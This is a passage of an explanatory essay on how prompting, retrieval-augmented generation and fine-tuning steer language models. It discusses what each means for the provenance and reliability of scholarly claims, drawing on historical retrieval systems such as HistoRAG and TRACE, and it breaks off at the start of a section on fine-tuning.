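# Retrieval, fine-tuning and prompting of language models, and what each means for scholarly claims

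## Three ways to steer a language model, and what a scholarly claim needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Scholars use them to search and summarise literature, to translate, to sort thousands of documents into categories, and sometimes to stand in for people who cannot be interviewed. Academic services have built them in too. *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of how to show readers the evidence behind a model's answers, lists Semantic Scholar's "Ask This Paper", JSTOR's AI research tool and Elicit as examples.

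A general model may do badly on particular material, such as one chemist's letters or a century of a physics journal, and a scholar can steer it in three ways. Prompting means writing instructions, examples or background for the model to work from. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG, or retrieval), software searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen texts or examples. The differences are easiest to see in how a model computes its next word.

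### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, in which "Trägheit" (inertia) and "Energieinhalt" (energy content) are split into three tokens each.

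A model's context and weights determine what it does with a string of tokens. The context is all the text the model has been given before it answers, plus whatever it has generated so far. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

From context and weights the model computes a probability for every possible next token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program draws one of these at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again. If it has drawn "all", the next round gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The whole process is the repeated use of one expression:

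p(next token | context; weights)

The bar means "given". The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the chance of getting "all the" here is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

The expression has no term for truth. If the context asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" and then "Darwin" are probable because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers, and a great deal about Darwin. The same calculation can produce a well-formed reference to an article that nobody wrote. The standard cautionary example is Galactica, a 2022 model trained on about 48 million scientific papers, reference works and related examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that it still generated authoritative-sounding falsehoods and fabricated references, and that its public demonstration closed shortly after release.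 Training on more scientific text had made the output read more like scientific writing without making each statement more reliable.

The random draw also matters to scholars because a model asked the same question twice can word its answer differently and occasionally give a different answer.

### Where the three methods act

Prompting means changing the context by hand. The model's weights stay the same, and whatever it picked up from the instructions is lost when the conversation ends. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning. A scholar seldom writes the whole context, though, because companies silently place their own text, the system prompt, before anything the user types. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long.

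Retrieval uses search to add text to the model's context. Software compares the question with a collection of documents and copies the closest passages into the context before the model answers. Chatbots that search the web work similarly. The model generates a search command, another program runs it, and the results go into the context. A passage in the context makes some continuations more probable, but the weights, which hold what the model learned in training, still influence the answer. An answer that appears beside a source therefore may not have come from it.

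Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights. In all basic training, the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. Three terms describe this process at different stages.

- Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round, over a corpus drawn mostly from the web.
- Continued pretraining repeats the exercise on texts that the first corpus contained too little of, such as biomedical papers or the journals of one period.
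- Fine-tuning in the narrow sense uses chosen examples of a task. The developers of BioGPT, a biomedical model, trained it on pairs such as a question about aspirin and the enzyme COX-1 together with the answer that aspirin inhibits COX-1.

People often say "fine-tuning" for both of the later rounds, since both start from an existing model and alter its weights.

Companies fine-tune every commercial chatbot before scholars use it. They need to, because a pretrained model does little except continue text. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model replied with a similar request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on many thousands of instructions and suitable responses. Companies next train it towards answers that people or other models have preferred, and then on problems with checkable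 solutions. Anthropic describes the process for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as "substantial post-training" aimed at an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the company's stated values. So a historian who only prompts a model still relies on a company's choices about how it answers, and one who fine-tunes usually builds on those choices.

Fixed weights also reflect only training data from before a cutoff date. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data of Claude Fable 5 run to January 2026. Any later information has to come from the model's context or from more training.

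### Five strategies for scholars

*Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich, 2025) surveys what these techniques offer to fields that rely on interpretation. It lists five strategies, with the idea behind each, the data it requires and a typical use. The table below summarizes that list and adds a right-hand column showing which part of the next-token expression each strategy changes.

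| Strategy | Idea | Data required | Typical use | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific pretraining | Expose the model to the language of a field or period, from scratch or by continued pretraining | A large corpus from the domain | Capturing the vocabulary of a field or time | Weights |
| Task-specific fine-tuning | Train on labelled examples | Labelled examples for each task | Classifying what citations do; extracting scientific entities | Weights |
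| Contrastive fine-tuning | Train on pairs of similar and dissimilar texts | Such pairs | Mapping research topics; detecting novelty | Weights |
| Prompt-based learning | State the task as instructions or examples | None, or fewer than 100 examples | Small labelling tasks; "co-reasoning" | Context, by hand |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Search outside documents and add what turns up | A document collection and embeddings for searching it | "Chatting with sources"; summarising a topic | Context, by search |

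Three of the five methods in the table change the model's weights, but some of these are harder for most scholars to use than others. Nearly all projects in these fields lack the data and computing power to pretrain a model from scratch. Simons and colleagues call this impractical for most of them and point to continued pretraining as the common substitute.

The models in the contrastive fine-tuning row usually produce embeddings rather than prose. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts judged similar have embeddings that lie close together. Retrieval systems commonly search by embeddings, so a scholar who chose retrieval to avoid training has normally still relied on a trained component. Whoever trained that component also chose what counts as similar. SPECTER, a model for scientific papers, was trained to judge similarity from citation links, and papers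 cite one another because of institutional ties and rhetorical habit as well as shared ideas.

Some models in the survey are used to label and compare texts rather than generate them. BERT and its relatives, which Simons and colleagues call full-context models, learned by filling in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Their context therefore includes what comes after a word as well as what comes before it, but the distinction between context and weights still applies.

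The survey closes by recommending that scholars treat the choice of model as an interpretive choice, learn enough about models to question their output, build test sets suited to their field, and use models to extend established methods without replacing them. In the journal version of March 2026, Simons and colleagues used more cautious wording in the table. "Chatting with sources" became "interactive sparring with source-linked excerpts", and "co-reasoning" was replaced by generating hypotheses and synthetic data. They also separated exploratory uses, where output is a proposal for a person to examine, from justificatory ones, where output is part of the evidence and needs a corresponding level of validation. One system can serve both uses. When a scholar questions an archive through retrieval, the generated reply may be exploratory while the retrieved passages serve as evidence.

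### What a scholarly claim needs

A language model's output can justify a claim only if it meets the standards that scholars apply to each other. The claim needs a real source that supports it and that others can find, and a procedure that others can repeat.

The most basic of these tests is whether the cited source exists, and a fabricated reference fails it. A harder test is whether a reader who checked the source would agree that it supports the claim. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls for connecting each substantive statement to an identified source, then checking that the source supports that precise statement. Human authors often skip this check. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* reports an earlier estimate that 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate, about half of them seriously so. The rate was 70% for one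 2020 paper on folic acid, but that paper was an outlier, and the rate for 19 others from the same laboratory was 12.3%. A fair judgement of a model's citations has to compare them with human error rates like these rather than with perfection.

A private chat is not findable, so it can serve as a source only for what the model produced that day. Repeatability requires more detail than most authors now report. In the journal version of their paper, Simons and colleagues want authors to record the tools, datasets, versions, prompts and preprocessing wherever they are relevant, so that others can audit the chain of evidence. For retrieval, the record would have to include the passages found, and for fine-tuning, the training examples. Even a complete record may not allow exact repetition, because outputs are randomly sampled and a company can change its system prompt or withdraw a model.

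Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, also requires an author to have authorial warrant, the capacity to understand, justify and defend each claim in their contribution. A declaration that "I used model X to suggest citations" describes what the author did, but does not show whether they could defend the result. Such declarations are also rare. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu in which roughly 70% of journals had policies on AI use, but about 0.1% of the articles examined since 2023 contained an explicit disclosure.

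His own test is what the output is used to decide. Using a model to gather candidate references is routine as long as the author assesses every item and does not treat the list as complete. An author who uses the output to settle which sources count has delegated some judgement, which may be permissible but requires checks suited to the task. He does not require that the author could have produced the result unaided. This seems the right place to draw the line, but warrant alone is not enough, because a scholar may understand and sincerely defend a claim whose source does not exist.

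### Provenance and reliability

The provenance of a model's statement is the record of which sources and steps it came from. It is easily confused with reliability, which is how often a method yields true statements on questions of a given kind. The same method can be reliable on questions about Victorian novelists and unreliable on Victorian patent law.

A statement can be true but have no provenance. A model without search will correctly answer that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*, but no record connects that answer to any of the documents the model was trained on.

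A statement can also have a source and be false. For decades authors wrote that William H. Stewart, US Surgeon General in the late 1960s, had declared infectious disease conquered, with later papers citing earlier ones. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* traced the remark to second-hand oral reports and then to a publication with an incorrect citation, and concluded that Stewart never promoted the idea.

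Some claims fall between these cases because they have a real source that supports them, but that source gives no evidence. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced a figure for how much of the globe lichens cover back to a 1987 publication that offered no evidence for it. They found 76 academic articles that repeated the figure, and those articles had been cited 4,125 times. A retrieval system that quoted one of these articles accurately would pass the tests of existence, support and findability, and only a reader who kept following the references would discover the problem.

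### Three uses of a model's output

How much provenance and reliability matter depends on how a scholar uses the output in an argument. For example, a historian might want to know what physicians around 1850 thought about contagion.

If the historian asks the model what the sources say and uses the answer as a report, everything said above about sources applies. The answer is a guide to documents that the historian must open, and it adds nothing to the evidence.

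The historian might instead have the model label five thousand case reports as favouring or opposing contagion, and count the labels. The output is then a measurement. Individual labels don't need footnotes, because the texts they describe are at hand. The claim depends on the error rate, which the historian can estimate by labelling a sample by hand, and on whether the labels capture the thing intended. Simons and colleagues describe a study that grouped uses of the word "theory" in nearly 4,000 digital humanities articles to separate its senses, but the groups mostly followed grammar. Another study they describe compared groupings of the word "Planck" with about 4,000 occurrences labelled by hand, and found that the groupings matched the expected senses reasonably well. The second result is more usable because the hand labels show how far to trust it, though it covers only one word.

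Finally, the historian might have the model answer as a physician of 1850 would have. This is simulation, and the output is evidence about the physician only if the model responds as such a person did. Psychologists have argued over whether models can simulate living people. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that models and people diverged when small changes of wording greatly altered a question's meaning. This held even for CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on responses from psychological studies. They want researchers to validate models against human responses for every new application. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, is more hopeful and offers methods for building realistic personas, but he too includes strategies for checking them against human data. He also proposes using models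 to study populations that researchers cannot reach, for which such data are hardest to get. For the physicians of 1850, the only check is what they left in writing, and some of that may already have been in the training corpus.

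## The case for retrieval: keep the sources outside the model

When a historian asks a model about the physicians of 1850, retrieval supplies documents with the answer. Advocates of retrieval want to keep the archive outside the model, as readable text in a collection that people control. A reader can then check a generated sentence against a passage, and an archivist can correct the collection without retraining the model. The argument depends on the software finding the right passages, which it does less consistently than users might expect.

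### From question to answer

Researchers use the German sales records in the Getty Provenance Index to trace the ownership of artworks, including those the Nazis looted. In *Retrieval-augmented generation for natural language art provenance searches*, Henrickson, Atwell and colleagues (2026) built a simple five-step retrieval system for a sample of 100,000 of these records. They wanted it to handle requests such as one for paintings by Picasso or Matisse that show families, women or children and were sold at the Fischer auction house in 1939.

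1. Software splits the documents into passages, often called chunks. An auction entry is short enough to be a single passage.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers (3,072 of them in this system), and the software stores the lists in an index.
3. The same model embeds the question, and the software ranks the passages by how close their embeddings lie to it.
4. The software copies the highest-ranking passages into the language model's context, along with the question and some instructions.
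5. The language model generates an answer from that context.

The usual measure of closeness in step 3 is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. The software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get the inner product. It then divides by the lengths of the two embeddings, treated as arrows in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if each embedding had only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 to a passage at (−0.6, 0.8), so the first passage would rank higher.

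Because embeddings place similar texts close together, a search for "Porträt" (portrait) can also find records that contain only the synonym "Bildnis". Henrickson and colleagues' system retrieves the 100 closest records, and a later version uses a second model to reorder them. GPT-4o then summarises the results and adds links to the scanned auction catalogues. The system is meant to produce a shortlist for an expert to verify.

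### The original formula

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name and wrote the method as a sum of probabilities:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

In this formula, x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is a retrieved passage. The first factor, p(z | x), is the weight that the search gives the passage. The second is the probability of the answer when the model has that passage in its context. The sum covers only the few highest-ranking passages, so it is an approximation that gives the rest of the collection zero weight.

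Suppose someone asks who was chancellor of West Germany in 1965, and the search returns two passages. An article on Ludwig Erhard's cabinet has a weight of 0.7, and with it in the context the model gives "Erhard" a probability of 0.9. A retrospective on Konrad Adenauer has a weight of 0.3, and with that passage the probability of "Erhard" is only 0.2. The total is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

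The calculation also shows how much each passage contributed. The cabinet article accounts for 0.63 of the 0.69, or about 91%.

The software computes the weights from the inner products of the question and passage embeddings, without dividing by length. It exponentiates these scores and scales the results to add up to 1. With two passages, a gap of about 0.85 between their scores produces weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

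Lewis and colleagues built one version that applies the sum to the whole answer and another that applies it separately to each token, so that different passages can dominate different parts of a sentence. They had the second version generate a quiz clue about Hemingway from five passages. One passage dominated at the start of the title "A Farewell to Arms" and another at the start of "The Sun Also Rises". After the first token of each title, the passages' weights evened out, which suggests that the model could finish the titles from what it learned in training.

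The collection was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. Lewis and colleagues also used fine-tuning. They trained the language model and the question-embedding model together on questions and answers, and left the passage embeddings unchanged.

### How current systems differ

Scholarly systems now generally use ready-made models and skip this joint training. They also replace the sum with a single probability, p(y | x, z₁, …, zₖ), which the model computes with all the retrieved passages in one context. This lets the model compare passages with one another, which historical questions often require. But no term in the calculation gives each passage's share, so the 91% in the Erhard example has no counterpart.

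Many systems now combine embeddings with keyword search, usually with BM25, a scoring rule that favours passages containing the question's rarer words. Some also have a model reword the question before searching, or rerank the results afterwards.

The largest change is the move to agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. After each search, it generates either another search or an answer. *A-RAG* (2026) describes two search tools. One returns the five passages whose embeddings are closest to a question's, unless the agent asks for a different number. The other matches exact words and returns short snippets, and its instructions recommend search terms of one to three words. The agent in *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) runs text-search commands on a Linux computer instead of using an index of embeddings. It changes the search pattern when a command fails or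 finds nothing useful.

Simple tools can work well in such a loop. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) compared embedding search with grep, a decades-old program that finds exact strings of characters. They tested both on 116 questions about long chat records, using several agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Grep generally led to more accurate answers, although the choice of agent program also strongly affected the scores. Chat records are modern and cleanly typed, so the result may not hold for scanned newspapers with misread letters and obsolete vocabulary.

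### Why keep the archive separate

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026), in *HistoRAG*, treat the language model as the reasoner and the documents as the archive. Retrieval keeps the two separate, so a historian can trace a generated statement back to specific sources. Fine-tuning, they argue, stores what the model has learned in its weights, where nobody can tell which document a statement came from.

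Keeping the sources outside the model also means they can be corrected. Lewis and colleagues described their collection as "human-readable" and "human-writable", and tested the second property by swapping one copy of Wikipedia for another. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for one mismatch and 4% for the other. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so replacing the text was enough to update the answers. An archive that corrects a misdated letter or a bad transcription could likewise update a system's answers without retraining the model.

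Historians need more than a link to a source. The French-language position paper *Aligner méthode historique et RAG*, by Puren, Bian and colleagues, sets out three requirements. Traceability means a reader can find the exact document and passage. Auditability means a reader can inspect the process, from the scanning and splitting of the text to the search settings and the prompt. Discussability means scholars can argue about a generated statement because the system keeps evidence apart from interpretation. To that end, they propose that the system label each statement as attested by a quoted passage, inferred from the evidence, or undecidable from what the search found, and that it decline to answer when the evidence is too weak.

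One of their own examples shows why the labels would help. The question is what hidden motive the deputy Freppel, a Catholic prelate, saw behind an 1887 French military law that would have conscripted seminarians, and how the press described the right's opposition to it. The answer draws on a parliamentary debate of 26 June and an article in the newspaper *L'Intransigeant* the following day, and attributes to "the press" the view that the opposition was unpatriotic. The passage shown for this comes only from *L'Intransigeant*. A historian would call the newspaper's view attested and the press's view, at best, inferred. The reference answer used for grading contains the same generalisation, so a system that repeated it would score full marks.

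### What the search leaves out

A reader can check the passages a system returns but can't easily check the ones it missed. Embedding search misses some kinds of text more than others.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested embedding models on pairs of texts that both contained the answer to a question but differed in one respect. One text was shorter, or gave the answer earlier, or repeated the relevant name, or spelled it exactly as the question did. The models tended to score that text higher. Spelling variants, for instance, are common in archives, and when the question was when "Seyhun" was born, the models scored a biography that used this spelling higher than the same biography under "Houshang Seyhoun".

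These preferences can outweigh the presence of an answer. Fayyaz and colleagues paired a short text that repeated a name but did not answer the question with a text that had the answer in the middle of unrelated material. Even the best retrieval models ranked the text with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. A language model given the misleading texts performed 34% worse than with no documents. The texts were artificial and deliberately combined several weaknesses, but a passage cut from a newspaper page can easily consist of one relevant item surrounded by others.

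Rewording the question helps to some extent. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tested five methods on six retrieval models. Having a language model simply rewrite the question worked best, cutting the average measure of bias by 54%. The number of combinations of model and bias that were statistically significant fell from 21 of 24 to 13. The measure is a t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error, so it falls if the preference shrinks or if the scores become noisier. Goyal and colleagues found that simple rewriting worked by making the scores noisier, so some of the improvement is a less consistent preference rather than a weaker one. The rewriting failed when several biases acted together. The retrieval models in both studies date from 2021 to 2023, and newer ones may do better.

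Some limits come from geometry rather than training. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers an embedding needs if some question is to be able to retrieve every possible set of k passages from a collection of n. Each set needs a question embedding that scores all its members clearly above everything else. Two different sets cannot share a question, and their questions have to lie a minimum distance apart. Only so many points with that spacing fit into a space of d dimensions, where d is the number of numbers in the embedding. The result is

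C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, and 2γ is the required gap between the lowest score inside the set and the highest score outside it. With γ at 0.1, a collection of 100,000 passages needs at least 42 dimensions for sets of 10, 329 for sets of 100, and 2,334 for sets of 1,000. Real models need more than these minimums. The limit matters little to a historian who wants one good passage, but it matters more to someone who wants several hundred scattered passages that nobody has connected before, as archival researchers often do.

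Weller and colleagues also built a test with 50,000 short lists of people's likes and questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two right answers. The embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right answers among their first 100 results, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. In a smaller version with 46 lists, replacing the liked things with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. The geometric limit can't explain the failures in the smaller version, because 12 dimensions are enough for 46 lists and the models had far more. The test is a good practical argument for running both embedding search and BM25.

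Mahadeshwar, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research*, put ten questions about Napoleon to three models, with and without historical documents in English, French and Dutch. The answers in the three languages took much the same flattened perspective until the documents were added, when the perspectives diverged in different ways in each language. Standard measures of text similarity largely missed the change, which appeared only when the researchers analysed how the wording framed events. This favours retrieval if a scholar wants to recover differences between national traditions, but it also means that whoever assembles the collection influences the answer.

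### HistoRAG: a system built around historical method

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, at the Humboldt University in Berlin, have developed the fullest scholarly version of retrieval so far, a general framework called HistoRAG. They tested it on 102,189 articles published between 1950 and 1979 in the West German news magazine *Der Spiegel*. They asked how the vocabulary of computers and automation changed, and what hopes and fears people had about them. The software split the articles into about 200,000 passages and turned each into an embedding of 768 numbers.

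Standard retrieval runs from question to answer without a pause, whereas HistoRAG stops partway so that the historian can review the sources. In the first phase, which its designers call *Heuristik* after the traditional German term for finding sources, the historian describes a topic and the system gathers passages. The historian then decides which passages to keep before a language model analyses them in response to a different question. In the designers' example, a search for "Mauer Berlin 1961" (Berlin Wall 1961) can collect material for later questions about rhetoric or representation that would make poor search terms.

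The second change is an equal quota of passages for each period. To show why quotas are necessary, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann searched with the vocabulary of different decades and looked at the 50 closest passages for each. The 1950s terms included "Elektronenhirn" (electronic brain), and the 1970s terms included "Computer" and "EDV" (electronic data processing). Of the passages found with the 1950s vocabulary, 48% came from the 1950s, twice that decade's share of the corpus. Of those found with the 1970s vocabulary, 72% came from the 1970s and none from the 1950s. A historian who searched with the later terms would have missed the 1950s, when the public discussion took shape.

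Combining all the terms in one search brought each decade's share of the results fairly close to its share of the corpus, but some five-year periods were still over- or underrepresented. The years 1950–1954 supplied 4.2% of the passages but 10.9% of the corpus, while 1965–1969 supplied 29.2% of the passages and 18.7% of the corpus. Keyword search was even more skewed, with over 61% of its articles from the 1970s and 10.7% from the 1950s.

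Like old vocabulary, uneven coverage skews the ranking. A period in which the magazine wrote a great deal about a topic fills the top results and crowds out sparser years. Quotas counter both effects, but they bring in less similar articles. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann report that the articles added by the quotas had an average similarity of 0.703 to the query, against 0.753 for those they displaced. They accept this because missing a source is worse for a historian than including a marginal one. Because quotas take the same number of passages from every period, the sample can no longer show how much the magazine wrote about computers in each period. A historian who wants to make that claim has to count in the full corpus.

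### A second model as judge

Similarity to a query is also a poor guide to whether a passage helps with a research question. An article about public fears of automation may use the same words as a letter from a frightened worker. HistoRAG therefore has a language model score each passage from 1 to 10 against criteria the historian writes. The model must generate its reasons, with evidence from the text, before the score. It scores each passage separately because, in early trials, models that received several passages at once tended to rank them against one another.

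Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann compared these scores with similarity on 120 passages from readers' letters, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The rank correlation was 0.275, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A 1956 letter, "Rationalisierer raus" ("Rationalisers out"), had one of the lowest similarities because its words were about rationalisation and conflict at work. The judge still gave it 9 out of 10 for its account of older workers who feared losing their jobs to automatic operation. A 1953 text shared more vocabulary with the query but treated the subject in general terms, and scored 6.

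The low correlation shows that the two measures differ, but it doesn't show that the judge is right. It probably also exaggerates the difference, because correlations tend to shrink when both measures vary so little. All the similarities lay between 0.733 and 0.808, and 87.5% of the judge's scores were 8 or higher. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann make this point themselves and treat the judge's score as one more signal that a historian can dispute. Scores from historians on the same letters would be a more informative comparison.

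Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann checked whether the result depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral Large each scored the same 30 letters. The correlation between every pair of models was above 0.96, so they put the letters in nearly the same order, but they used the scale differently. Claude and DeepSeek averaged about 4.3 to 4.4, while Mistral's scores never fell below 5, even for a letter about Japanese competition that its own output described as having no connection with technology. A rule such as "keep everything that scores 7 or more" would therefore produce a different body of evidence with each model. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann recommend keeping a fixed percentage of the ranking instead. The sample was small and included some very easy cases, so agreement on borderline letters is likely to be lower.

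### Keyword and embedding search find different letters

Readers' letters make up 11% of the *Der Spiegel* corpus but only 3.9% of the articles that a keyword search for computing terms found, presumably because readers used everyday words. The keyword search found 163 letters, and a separate embedding search, with quotas, returned passages from 134. Only 21 letters appeared in both.

Of those 21, the judge gave 16 a score of 7 or more. Of the 113 letters that only the embedding search found, 26 were useful by that standard and the other 87 were noise. Many of the 26 used words such as "Rationalisierung" or "Arbeitslosigkeit" (unemployment). A longer keyword list could have caught them, but it would also have matched thousands of articles unrelated to computers.

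These figures don't show that embedding search is better. The judge's exploratory scores suggest that most of the 142 letters found only by keyword search were highly relevant too, and Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann don't rank the methods. The overlap was small partly because the embedding search stopped at 150 passages, and a longer list would presumably have included more of the keyword letters. Even so, a historian who used either method alone would have missed relevant letters.

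### Zwischentexte: generated text as a proposal

In its second phase, HistoRAG generates text about the selected sources. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann call the results *Zwischentexte*, or intermediate texts, which stand between the sources and the historian's argument. Each contains a proposed interpretation, with citations, and the historian has to verify, reject or develop it. The method allows for the expected failure of some proposals.

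To test this, they assembled 65 readers' letters. They automatically included letters that scored 7 or more, excluded those that scored 2 or less, and had a historian decide on the rest. Several models then generated texts about the hopes and fears in the letters, turning points in sentiment, and the everyday use of the word "Rationalisierung". Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 combined the findings into longer syntheses.

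Several of the syntheses contained the claim that 1964 brought a "Stimmungsumschwung", a change of mood. The cited evidence was a letter whose writer complained that *Der Spiegel*'s coverage practically created a mood of panic. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann followed the link to the letter, by Hans Benzinger of Nuremberg, and found that the quotation was accurate. But the full letter shows that Benzinger was objecting to a contradiction, because the magazine had published both an editorial that spread panic and an interview that played the danger down. His letter is therefore better evidence of an argument about the press than of a change in public feeling.

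The claim also draws on readers other than Benzinger, who responded to a 1964 cover story on automation in anxious, even existential terms. If the date held, it would revise an established account by the historian Annette Schuhmann, in which early euphoria gave way to anxiety in the late 1970s. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann present the earlier date as a hypothesis to test, which seems right because their procedure was likely to produce such a finding. The search targeted letters about hopes and fears, the judge favoured those that expressed them openly, and one of the prompts asked for turning points. A cover story also tends to bring in a burst of letters on its subject. The agreement between syntheses is weak evidence, since all of them drew on the same 65 letters. A proper test would sample letters on automation without regard to mood and compare the share of fearful ones before and after 1964.

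The error with "Rationalisierung" was different. The generated texts consistently treated the word as meaning automation or unemployment caused by technology. For readers in the 1950s, it also recalled the rationalisation movement of the Weimar Republic, which some of them had lived through. The letters did not explain this because their readers did not need it explained, so the search could not find an explanation. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann noticed the mistake because they knew the history.

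This is a harder problem for the case for retrieval than a false quotation would be, because a reader could open every cited letter, find every quotation correct, and still accept the wrong reading. The model's assumptions can affect the interpretation even when the archive is kept outside the model. They can also enter earlier, because the judge that selects the letters is a language model. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann acknowledge that a commercial model assesses a text from the 1950s through present-day frameworks learned in training, which the historian can neither see nor control. For this reason, they suggest exploring open or specialised models.

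Their evidence is also limited to one magazine, in one language, on one subject, and much of it comes from readers' letters, which are shorter and more emotional than most articles. They have not yet studied whether practising historians work better with the system or just find it slow. The software is free to reuse, but anyone who wants to repeat the experiments has to get the articles from the publisher.

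### Should an agent do the searching?

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann chose not to build an agent. They object that an agent decides what to search for, which results to prefer and how to frame them, and that the historian can't see or contest these decisions. They would let agents format references or find duplicate documents, where the right result is clear, but they consider deciding which sources matter part of the historian's own work. They don't doubt that agents are capable, and say one could easily split a research question into search queries. But historians who do this themselves, they add, have to think about the difference between what they are searching for and what they want to know.

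Puren's group has since built an agent meant to meet such concerns. The agent, described in *TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026), finds sources in French parliamentary debates and newspapers. A language model first divides the question into smaller ones, each aimed at either the debates or the press. For each one, the system collects candidates by keyword, by embedding and, where the question names a date, by date. The agent then alternates between searching and reviewing. It marks each passage as accepted, rejected or on hold, and writes a short reason for each acceptance. At the end it reconsiders the passages on hold in light of everything it has found. The output is a ranked list of documents, each with a record of the smaller question, the search and the reason that led to it.

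Bian and colleagues tested TRACE on 1,752 questions about 3,386 documents from 1887. The table gives the average share of the correct documents that appeared among the first ten results.

| Type of question | Keyword search (BM25) | Embedding search | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 0.774 | 0.879 | 0.893 |
| Several sources, general | 0.596 | 0.665 | 0.889 |
| Sources linked by a shared name | 0.623 | 0.665 | 0.750 |
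| Comparison of viewpoints | 0.180 | 0.302 | 0.674 |
| All questions | 0.643 | 0.734 | 0.856 |

TRACE barely improves on embedding search when one document holds the answer, but it has an advantage when a question needs several. It more than doubles the score on questions that compare viewpoints, the type closest to historical argument. The biggest single improvement came from dividing the question, which Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann want historians to do for themselves. Using an agent was not enough on its own, since a stripped-down version whose agent only searched and reviewed scored 0.688, below plain embedding search. *A-RAG*'s agent scored only 0.385 on the same test, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because the agent does not rank its results, so Bian and colleagues had to list them in the order it found them.

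The study also supports HistoRAG's finding that different searches return different sources. Combining keyword and embedding search recovered 78.9% of the correct documents, compared with 70.1% for the better of the two alone.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. With the cheaper of the two language models that Bian and colleagues tried, a question cost about two cents and took nearly three minutes of model time and an average of 34 calls to the model. Since March 2026 a prototype has been open to 24 researchers at six institutions, who have run several hundred searches. But the benchmark covers a single year, and Bian and colleagues fixed some of the system's settings while developing it on the same corpus, so it may do less well on other material. Like HistoRAG, the system has not yet been tested in a user study, and it is still unclear whether the recorded reasons help experts verify sources.

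TRACE answers part of the objection to agents, since a historian can look up why the agent accepted a document. The agent's rejections are more worrying, because a historian who works only from the final list will not see the rejected documents. Of the correct documents missing from the top ten, the agent had found 36.8% and dismissed them as irrelevant, and no search had found another 36.5%.

HistoRAG has this problem too. For the 65 letters, its judge excluded everything that scored 2 or less, and no historian reviewed those exclusions. Both systems therefore leave some of the selection to a model, and they differ mainly in how much of it a person oversees. That difference may narrow, because Bian and colleagues plan to add checkpoints where historians could revise the smaller questions, inspect the passages on hold before the agent rejects them, and adjust the list of accepted documents.

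## The case for fine-tuning: train the model on the material

Retrieval could not supply the older meaning of "Rationalisierung" in Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's letters, so the language model relied on what was already encoded in its weights. Advocates of fine-tuning would change those weights. They expect a model trained on thousands of articles from the period to pick up associations, turns of phrase and ways of classifying things that recur throughout the corpus, even if no article states them explicitly.

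### What a training step does

Training starts from a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. This measure, the loss, is an average over the tokens the model is supposed to predict:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(target token | context; weights)

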